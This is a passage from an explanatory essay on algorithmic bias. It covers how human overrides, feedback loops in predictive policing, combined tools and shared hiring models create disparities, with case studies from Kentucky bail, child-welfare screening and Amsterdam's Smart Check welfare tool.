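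The city can audit such a tool without knowing anything about its training data. It could take 1,000 applications and make two copies of each that differ only in the name, one typical of group A and the other of group B. Suppose the tool flags both copies of 80 applications, only the group B copy of 45, and only the group A copy of 15. It has then flagged 12.5% of the applications under group B names and 9.5% under group A names. A split as uneven as 45 to 15 would be very rare if names made no difference.

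The city would have to run this test on every prompt it was considering, and again whenever the supplier updated the model. The test would also miss some kinds of bias. If the tool penalised irregular incomes, which might be more common in group B, it would penalise both copies of an application equally. To detect this bias, the city would need to compare the tool's flags with the true errors in each group.

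A datasheet for the model's training text might show that most of it was in English or came from certain websites. This could be a reason for caution, but the city could not learn from it how the model would respond to a Turkish surname on a housing application.

### When better data removes a disparity

In other cases, changing the data works. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that face-analysis models gave better results on darker faces once companies had better data. IBM, for example, responded to criticism partly by building a new dataset with images from Bollywood films. A datasheet that included a count of darker faces could have revealed the original problem.

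How a company obtains better data also matters. According to the same article, Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. A count of faces would make the dataset look like an improvement, but a full datasheet would have to explain how the contractors recruited the people they photographed and whether those people gave proper consent.

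Reweighting, which Amsterdam used for its welfare tool, can sometimes correct an imbalance without new data. But in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021), Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues warn that reweighting or resampling often can't solve the problem directly, because data about people reflect existing inequalities. They support datasheets, but also recommend changing how models are trained, such as by adding a measure of fairness to the training objective.

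Either remedy requires developers to decide what counts as fair, and they may not realise they are doing so. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined the online documentation of 20 methods for reducing bias. They could not find a stated definition of fairness for the reweighting method in AIF360, a well-known software toolkit. They propose a standard information sheet that would give each method's definition of fairness and the kinds of data and models it suits.

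## Bias from the people who act on the scores

A tool's output usually goes to a person, such as a judge or caseworker, who may disagree with it. If that person overrides the tool more often for one group than for another, the overrides can create a disparity that neither the data nor the model contains, even when developers have chosen the target, threshold and model well. Overrides can also remove a disparity that the model would have produced.

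### From flags to actions

Caseworkers may act on cases that the tool flagged and on cases that it didn't. A group's action rate, the share of its cases on which they act, is therefore

action rate = flag rate × share of flags followed + (1 − flag rate) × share of unflagged cases acted on

Suppose the city's tool flags 20% of applications in each group, and caseworkers never investigate an unflagged application. If they investigate 60% of the flagged applications in group A and 90% in group B, the overall investigation rates are 12% for group A and 18% for group B. The table adds two situations in which caseworkers' discretion makes these rates equal.

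| Situation | Group | Flag rate | Flags followed | Unflagged cases investigated | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides create a gap | A | 20% | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| | B | 20% | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| Overrides remove a gap | A | 20% | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| | B | 30% | 60% | 0% | 18% |
| Extra investigations remove a gap | A | 20% | 60% | 7.5% | 18% |
| | B | 20% | 90% | 0% | 18% |

Equal action rates can still hide unequal treatment. When the extra investigations are included, a third of the people caseworkers investigate in group A were never flagged by the tool, while everyone they investigate in group B was flagged.

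Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little scrutiny. In the extreme case, caseworkers act on every flagged application and no others, so the action rate equals the flag rate and any bias in the model fully reaches applicants. But people don't always defer to tools. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's, and others in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed the human alternative. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a tool's advice.

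### Bail in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky set bail by phone, usually in a few minutes. A defendant who can't pay stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who spent 83 days there because he did not have $7,500.

From March 2011 to June 2013, court employees scored defendants on a fixed twelve-question checklist, mostly about their criminal history. They told the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the score itself. From June 2011, a new law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases qualified. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

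In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which the law recommended nothing. Lenient bail became 15 percentage points more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, up from 31%, so judges overrode the recommendation more than half the time. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

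In slides on the same research, Albright compares Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail if judges had followed the risk levels automatically | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.3 points |
| Lenient bail in practice | 36.7% | 46.0% | 9.3 points |

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the 9.3-point gap came from overrides. Just above the threshold for high risk, judges granted lenient bail in about 16% of cases. If that rate held for all high-risk defendants, judges must have followed about 39% of the lenient recommendations for Black defendants and 48% of those for white defendants. If they had followed 48% for both groups, the gap would have been about one point.

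This doesn't necessarily mean that individual judges treated Black defendants worse. Albright found that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations in general. Where the share of Black defendants was 10 points higher, the response was 3.8 points weaker, after allowing for factors such as judges' experience and local crime rates.

To see how this could produce a gap, imagine two counties with 1,000 lenient recommendations each, where each judge follows the same share of them for Black and white defendants. In one county, 100 of the defendants are Black and the judge follows 50% of the recommendations. In the other, 400 are Black and the judge follows 30%. Across both counties, 42% of the white defendants receive lenient bail, compared with 34% of the Black defendants.

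*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), an earlier analysis of 383,080 bail decisions about men made by 563 judges, also found some signs that the same judge treated Black and white defendants differently. Differences between judges explained most of the widening racial gap among low-risk defendants, but among moderate-risk defendants a gap remained even between those who saw the same judge in the same month. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Albright calls the evidence for this only suggestive, and the main text of the 2025 paper leaves out the racial comparison.

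A datasheet for Kentucky's court records could have described the defendants and the checklist, but not how judges would react to a law that didn't yet exist.

### Sentencing in Virginia and an online experiment

Virginia gave judges risk scores to consider when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways and apparently had aims besides predicting risk. A judge might, for example, think that a young person deserves a lighter sentence even if young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

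*Man and machine* lists age, marital status, employment and race among the characteristics that predicted these departures, and links being Black to longer sentences. Stevenson's abstract for *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021) also mentions racial disparities in the scores themselves. Virginia therefore had one problem that a description of the data might have revealed and another that arose when judges used the scores.

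In real courts, judges may know something relevant that researchers don't, but an experiment can control what people see. *Man and machine* summarises an online experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants who saw a tool's recommendations predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than those who didn't, though less accurately than the tool alone. The recommendations lowered the false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but their effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. The participants knew their answers wouldn't send anyone to jail, so the experiment is better evidence that people can use the same advice unequally than of how often judges do so.

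### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Overrides had the opposite effect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When the county receives reports of possible child neglect, it decides which families to investigate. Since August 2016, it has used a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The original version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would enter foster care. A screener reads the report, checks the family's records and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

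Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared about two years of these decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of at least 15 and nobody else. They found that workers had reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20 points to 9. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, corrected the figures:

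| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The hypothetical policy would also have led to more investigations overall, which could exaggerate the contrast. But the gap would also have been wide, at 11.7 points, if the county had investigated only the children in the tool's highest category, for whom investigation is the default. It would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children.

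Cheng and colleagues interviewed the workers and found that they considered each family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. One worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), said that a prison sentence ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If old prison records are more common among Black parents, disregarding them would narrow the gap even if the worker wasn't thinking about race.

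*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. The paper compares decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to choose an investigation when a report involved a Black child. This gap then fell by 3.3 points, with the reduction concentrated among high-risk reports. The gap in removals of children from their homes also narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. These findings call for some caution because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

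In the corrected figures, the racial gap fell from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger reduction, perhaps because they counted reports instead of children and covered more years. But in both analyses, the gap was smaller when people had the tool than when they didn't. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people using the tool also produced a smaller gap than the tool would have alone.

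Automation bias doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study of a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though nobody had told them which were which.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Comparisons over time can mislead because other things change too. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They note that an earlier field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covered only one judge. Their own trial involved about 170 workers and 4,681 children.

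Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. The tool didn't use race, and it made no recommendation.

Without the score, workers were nearly twice as likely to investigate Black children as other children with the same predicted risk. With it, they investigated low-risk Black children about as often as other low-risk children. The size of this improvement is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups Grimon and Mills compared.

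The evidence that children were safer is stronger. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and visits for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068). The total number of investigations did not increase, and workers did not shift their attention towards children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think that workers who had the score didn't need to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and on the new allegation, which the tool didn't take into account.

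The formula is less useful for a tool like this one, because workers had no flags to follow or override and the score apparently helped them interpret other information.

### What decides the direction

The settings differed in several ways that might explain why the racial gap widened in one and narrowed in the others.

| | Kentucky | Allegheny County | Colorado county |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A risk level, with a recommendation if it was low or moderate | A score, with investigation as the default for the highest scores | A score |
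| How they decided | One judge, in a few minutes | A screener, then a supervisor | A team that had to agree unanimously |
| Racial gap compared with people alone | Wider | Narrower | Probably narrower |

One difference is how the tools presented their results. Kentucky's checklist labeled any score from 6 to 13 points "moderate", which left judges plenty of room for interpretation. A score of 3 out of 20 is harder to read as a warning, and Grimon and Mills suggest that it may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

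Judges also respond to incentives. McKay points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision, when the defendant misses a hearing or commits a crime. Albright thinks a lenient recommendation encourages lenient bail because the judge can share the blame for a mistake with the legislature. This protection may matter less to judges in some counties than in others, which would be one explanation for the uneven response in Kentucky.

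People are also more likely to improve on a tool if they have information it lacks and time to think. Child-welfare workers had a description of the latest allegation. Judges learned about the alleged crime, but much of what they heard about the defendant was already in the checklist. In Colorado, the training used examples where following the score would be wrong, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no previous reports. The tool also improved equity more when teams were larger. A heavy workload could remove these advantages, since a caseworker with two minutes per file can do little more than accept the flag or rely on a first impression.

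None of these explanations is established, because the settings differed in many ways at once. A better test would randomly vary one feature, such as whether a judge sees a level or a score. People within one institution also differ. *Man and machine* cites a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the tool recommended, although others presumably did not.

People who act on scores can reduce bias outside child welfare too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, found that recruiters' selections from an AI system's list of candidates were fairer by gender than the list itself, though some bias remained.

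### Overrides as data

Defenders of documentation can reply that overrides are data too. Once an office records them, someone can write a datasheet for the records and state how often staff follow flags for each group. The Kentucky and Allegheny studies were possible only because courts and agencies had kept such records.

To calculate the second half of the formula, the office would need to record every case, including unflagged ones. Each entry would need the score, the version of the tool, the threshold at the time, the final decision, the reason for any override, the applicant's group and a code for the person who decided. Without that code, an auditor in Kentucky could not have distinguished judges who treated defendants unequally from judges who responded differently to the law.

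Definitions matter as much as completeness. Allegheny's original data gave some children redundant identification numbers, and researchers and officials excluded families with already open cases in different ways. When Stapleton and colleagues corrected both problems, their estimate of the racial gap barely changed, but the tool alone went from appearing 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it to appearing 2 points less accurate. A good datasheet for the override records would have explained these problems from the start.

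Small offices may also have too few cases to detect a difference between groups. If caseworkers followed 90% of flags in one group and 60% in the other, the city would need about 30 flagged cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a smaller difference, such as 48% versus 39% in Kentucky, it would need about 470 per group, and many more to examine individual caseworkers.

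The city can't tell from its records alone, however many it has, whether an override was justified. It would also have to find out what happened in comparable cases, including those that nobody investigated. The reasons staff give may not help much, particularly if staff learn that a phrase like "flight risk" is always accepted. A supervisor could reread a random sample of files, with the score and the applicant's group hidden, to check whether the reasons hold up equally well for both groups.

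Documentation of this kind could reveal bias that a datasheet for the training data cannot. But the office could write it only once people were using the tool, and would have to update it whenever the staff, instructions or display changed. It would describe how an institution makes decisions, which critics say a description of the training data leaves out.

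## Bias from feedback and from chains of decisions

In a feedback loop, a tool's decisions affect the data it later learns from. For example, the invented city's flags influence which applications enter its case files. Much of the research on such loops concerns predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to recommend where officers patrol. Other problems appear only when several tools make decisions about the same people, even if each tool seems fair when tested alone.

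### An urn model of police patrols

In 2017, Ensign and colleagues explained the policing loop with an urn of coloured balls, a model mathematicians use to study chance. The urn might hold 60 red balls for crimes recorded in a city's northern district and 40 blue balls for crimes recorded in the south. Each morning, the police draw a ball at random and send the day's patrol to the matching district. They then put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol found a crime.

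Patrols therefore follow recorded crime, and new records appear only where patrols go. Suppose a patrol has the same 50% chance of finding a crime in either district, so an accurate record would be split 50 to 50. The patrol finds an average of 0.3 crimes a day in the north (60% × 50%) and 0.2 in the south (40% × 50%), so the expected split stays at 60 to 40, even after ten years of new records.

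Starting from 60 and 40, chance leaves the north's eventual share between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cities. Chance matters much more if the urn starts with only five balls of each colour. The split then ends up at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in just over half of cities, even though the districts are identical and the original record was accurate.

If the true crime rates differ, patrols drift towards one district. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 30% of days in the north and 20% of days in the south, so the north has 60% of the crime. The urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. Ignoring chance, the north's share of the balls passes the correct 60% when the urn holds about 280 balls. It reaches 75% at 1,800 balls and 90% at about 40,000, and keeps rising towards 100%, so the south eventually gets almost no patrols despite having 40% of the crime.

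Crimes that residents report weaken this loop because they enter the record no matter where the police patrol. If residents report as many crimes in each district as a daily patrol there would find, the north's share settles at about 65%. If they report a fifth as many, it settles at about 77%.

Victims' crime reports can also introduce bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, regardless of the actual crime rate.

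### Correcting for where the police looked

Ensign and colleagues' correction weights each discovery according to how likely a patrol was to be there to make it. When the chance of a patrol is 60% in the north and 40% in the south, a crime found in the north counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67 crimes, and one found in the south as 1/0.4, or 2.5. In the example with equal rates, the record then grows on an average day by

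- north: 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/0.6 = 0.5
- south: 0.4 × 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 0.5

The old imbalance now shrinks, with the north's share falling from 60% to about 51% by the time the weighted discoveries add up to 900 crimes. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, the same correction leads to the accurate split of 60 to 40.

To calculate the weights, a developer needs to know how likely a patrol was in each district on each day, and whether officers discovered each crime or a resident reported it. The crime records may contain neither fact. A datasheet's questions about how the data was collected could bring out both, which is a strong argument for documentation. A general statement that officers recorded the crimes on patrol would alert a developer to the loop, but correcting for it requires the patrol schedules. The correction also can't help with a district that patrols never visit, because there are no discoveries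 to weight.

The benefits office could use the same method if it investigated some unflagged applications at random and recorded every application's chance of selection.

### Drug crimes in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested real software on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company whose software divides a city into small squares and predicts the crime rate in each. The predicted rate in a square at time t is

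λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-term background rate, and the sum adds a contribution for each crime recorded there at an earlier time tᵢ. Each contribution is largest just after the crime and fades at a speed that depends on ω, while θ sets its overall size. A new record therefore raises the prediction whether crime has increased or officers have just looked harder.

To estimate drug use without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. When they ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was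 about the same.

The algorithm produced this disparity without feedback, by reproducing an imbalance already in the records. A datasheet could have documented that imbalance. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20% more crimes in the targeted squares, and added those crimes to the data used for later predictions. The predicted rates in targeted squares then exceeded those elsewhere by a growing margin. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation can't establish how strong the feedback would be in practice.

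Lum answers several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG. One objection was that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replies that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that reports can be as uneven as arrests. Another was that people don't always use drugs where they live, so the estimated map of drug use would be wrong. Lum replies that the feedback loop doesn't depend on that map, because targeted patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative.

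Chapman, Grylls and colleagues gave predictive policing software completely random crime data and still obtained biased feedback loops, which they attribute to the choice of model. Semsar and colleagues doubt this explanation because the simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas, so hotspots might have formed because officers were scarce. They also note that no hotspots formed when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. The urn with five balls of each colour suggests that a loop can arise without biased data or an elaborate model, as long as new records come only from places chosen using the old ones.

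### Evidence for and against loops in practice

Semsar and colleagues ran their own 300-day simulation for Baltimore, starting in January 2019. They gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the officer's neighbourhood, so three officers in the same neighbourhood would together detect 87.5% of its crimes. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever crimes have recently clustered.

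With PredPol, the distribution of police relative to crime became more uneven between neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios tested. The same happened in six of the eight with an older method, which bases hot spots on the past month's crimes. On average, PredPol distributed police more evenly than the older method and was more accurate. A police force that switched from PredPol to the older method would therefore still have a feedback loop.

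When PredPol's algorithm used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. The simulation assumed that patrols don't affect how much crime people commit. If patrols prevent crime, they could reduce crime records in the places they visit, and the loop would correct itself.

A randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police found no sign that predictive policing software caused racial bias in arrests. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the source chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports that the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly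 between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the target areas were about twice as common on algorithm days, but so was crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

The trial provides less evidence about feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, so neither method had a separate crime record in which a feedback loop could build up. Any bias in the algorithm's maps may also have been present in the analysts' maps. Mohler helped develop the algorithm, but the paper openly acknowledges that the result may not hold for software that uses arrests, or for offences where officers have more discretion. The software in the trial used data on burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report.

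Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the use of PredPol software in an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million residents. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software used to choose which squares to patrol. The software kept calculating targets the old way too, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare squares officers were told to patrol with similar squares they weren't.

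Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target squares per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. But recorded traffic incidents seemed to increase, and the additional arrests for them were disproportionately of Black people. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no comparable fall for Black people.

Jabri concludes that the direction of a feedback loop depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter car theft, a target square has fewer recorded thefts and is less likely to remain a target. If patrols mainly discover offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, the square has more recorded offences and attracts more patrols. This jurisdiction's software used car theft but not traffic incidents, so its loop may have been partly self-correcting. But it also used calls about gunfire, which became more common where officers patrolled.

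The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports persistent racial and income disparities in the places that PredPol targeted, based on more than 5.9 million real predictions. This establishes that the software's recommendations were unequal, but not the cause, which could be feedback, biased original records, or real differences in crime.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know where officers went, how police learned of each crime and what the software recommended over time. The police hold most of this information and the supplier holds the rest. A datasheet written before deployment could include a warning about feedback loops, but researchers would need records kept during deployment to detect one.

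### Fair tools that are unfair together

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that tools can be fair on their own but unfair in combination. Their main definition of fairness is that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances of a good outcome.

Suppose a website has space for one advertisement, and two advertisers decide separately whether to bid for each visitor. One advertises jobs and the other household goods, and the household goods advertiser always wins if both bid. A woman and a man visit the site. They are equally qualified for the jobs, but the woman is more interested in household goods.

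| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bid from the household goods advertiser | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a bid from the job advertiser | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of seeing the job advertisement | 40% | 72% |

The woman sees the job advertisement only if the job advertiser bids and the household goods advertiser doesn't, which has a 40% chance (80% × 50%). Each advertiser is fair by Dwork and Ilvento's definition, because the job advertiser treats equally qualified people alike and the household goods advertiser responds to a real difference in interest. But together they give the man nearly twice the woman's chance of seeing the job advertisement.

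Dwork and Ilvento prove that such a combination exists for any two tasks in which some differences between people matter, and for any rule about who wins when both bid. They don't claim that every combination is unfair. As a remedy, they suggest that the website choose an advertiser at random before either bids. If each advertiser gets half of the opportunities, the woman and the man both have a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. However, the space stays empty more often.

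A simpler repair could hide the problem. If the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement, it might bid more for women in general. But if the household goods advertiser bids most aggressively for new mothers, the job advertisement will reach more women without children and still hardly any mothers. The overall figures for men and women could then look equal. The job advertiser might not discover the remaining gap, because its data probably doesn't record who is a parent, and the law may forbid asking. The website is better placed to detect the pattern because it sees both sets of bids.

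Unfairness can also arise when several institutions make the same kind of decision. Suppose one student has a 10% chance of admission at each of five colleges, and a slightly better-qualified student has a 20% chance. If a difference of 10 points fairly reflects their qualifications, each college is fair. But if the colleges decide independently, the first student has a 41% chance of getting in somewhere and the second has a 67% chance, a difference of 26 points. Dwork and Ilvento show that the gap does not widen if every college admits each student with a probability of at least 50%.

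They also find that tools that seem unfair in isolation can form a fair system, so testing components separately can make a fair system look unfair or an unfair one look fair. This is a problem for both model cards and datasheets, since each usually describes one component.

Chains that include a language model can be even harder to examine. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the crisis, and the company receives a formal report about what may have been momentary stress. Several organisations supply these parts, and Neumann and Singh argue that each typically sees only the part it manages,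 so usually nobody can observe the whole chain.

### Five employers with one tool

Errors can also accumulate when many institutions use the same tool. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and 10,000 good applicants apply to all five. Each employer then wrongly rejects 2,000 people, but the number who get no interview from any employer depends on whether the employers reject the same people.

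| How the employers screen applicants | Good applicants whom all five reject | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tools | 0.03% | 3 |
| One tool shared by three employers, two independent tools | 0.8% | 80 |
| Five different tools with a common weakness | 1.6% | 156 |
| One tool shared by three employers, another shared by two | 4% | 400 |
| One tool shared by all five | 20% | 2,000 |

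The first figure is 20% multiplied by itself five times. With one shared tool, the other employers also reject any applicant whom the first wrongly rejects. In the row with a common weakness, a fifth of the good applicants have unusual careers. Each tool has a 60% chance of rejecting them and a 10% chance of rejecting the other good applicants, so the average is still 20%.

Auditing each employer separately would show the same error rate for each one, and could show no difference between groups, even if all the employers were rejecting the same few thousand people.

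Independent tools don't remove group differences. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants in group A and 30% in group B. If their tools make errors independently, 0.03% of good applicants in group A and 0.24% in group B get no interview, a ratio of nearly eight to one. If the employers share one tool, the ratio is only 1.5 to one, but far more good applicants get no interview, 20% in group A and 30% in group B.

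Algorithmic monoculture is widespread reliance on the same tools or data. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues hypothesise that when tools share components, the same people will more often receive the same outcome from all of them. According to a figure cited in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service, as do eight of the ten largest American federal agencies. But a supplier may build a different model for each client, so organisations that share a supplier don't necessarily share a model.

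*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined this in a real market, using job applications processed by models from the supplier pymetrics. It found 42 models used for positions at more than one company and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. But very few people applied to different employers that used the same model, so the extreme case in the last row of the table was rare.

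The study therefore focused on people who applied for several positions screened by any of the supplier's models. Among those who applied for four, 10% were rejected from all four. Four employers that each independently rejected 56% of applicants would also reject 10% of them every time, so this figure needs a baseline. The study keeps each employer's rejection rate the same and calculates how often applicants chosen at random, a different one for each employer, would all be rejected. A higher rate of repeated rejection would show that the decisions are related, but not that they are wrong, because some applicants may be unsuitable for all the positions.

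*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to agree even when they are wrong, so employers may not avoid the problem by choosing different ones. It also simulated hiring markets in which firms used the same model, picked models at random or made uncorrelated decisions. Results for firms that pick different models would be closer to the row with a common weakness than to the row with independent tools.

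### Whether repeated rejection is unfair

The philosophers Creel and Hellman argue that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair even if the tools are accurate overall. In later work, Creel adds that the excluded people could reasonably object to a monoculture if a cheap, feasible alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to others.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions this objection by considering who finally gets a job rather than who passes the first screening. In the hiring model from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), firms take turns in a random order, and each hires its favourite among the candidates still available. If five firms with one vacancy each choose from ten good candidates, five people get jobs whether the firms share a ranking or use independent tools, though the choice of tools affects which five.

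This is a good reply when the number of places is fixed, but a much weaker one when institutions could accept everyone who qualifies, as banks often can with loans and benefits offices with claims. If the five employers in the table were lenders, independent tools would leave 3 good applicants in 10,000 without any loan, while a shared tool would leave 2,000. Even with a fixed number of jobs, a shared tool could repeatedly rank the same kind of person near the bottom.

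An employer can't detect this from its own records, which don't show what happened to applicants elsewhere. Applicants know how often they have been rejected, but rarely which tools were involved or whether the decisions were mistaken. The supplier can compare decisions across its own clients, but not with decisions made using other suppliers' tools. Datasheets could reveal that apparently separate tools were trained on the same data. To find out how many good applicants those tools had shut out, someone would still have to link applications across employers and determine who was qualified.

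## A documented tool that failed in live use: Amsterdam's Smart Check

The invented city's tool resembles a real Dutch one, Smart Check. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to flag welfare applications for investigation, and tried it on real applicants in 2023. The city had documented and tested the tool more thoroughly than is usual and had corrected a bias that the tests revealed, but different biases appeared in live use. Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and had the city run further tests on its own data.

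### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam had reason to be careful after a national scandal over child care benefits, in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations, describes how officials hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those they did investigate. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) gives the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city predicted that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

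Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to the investigations department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its input features, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

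Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating. No one could lose their benefits because of a flag alone. One employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third from another department made the decision.

### Assessments and objections

The city published an entry on Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The entry names the data sources and mentions assessments of data protection, human rights and information security. It also describes instructions and training meant to stop staff from trusting the tool too much, but it lists no datasheet. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

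The Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a website on the city's research, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

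### The first model

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
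| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

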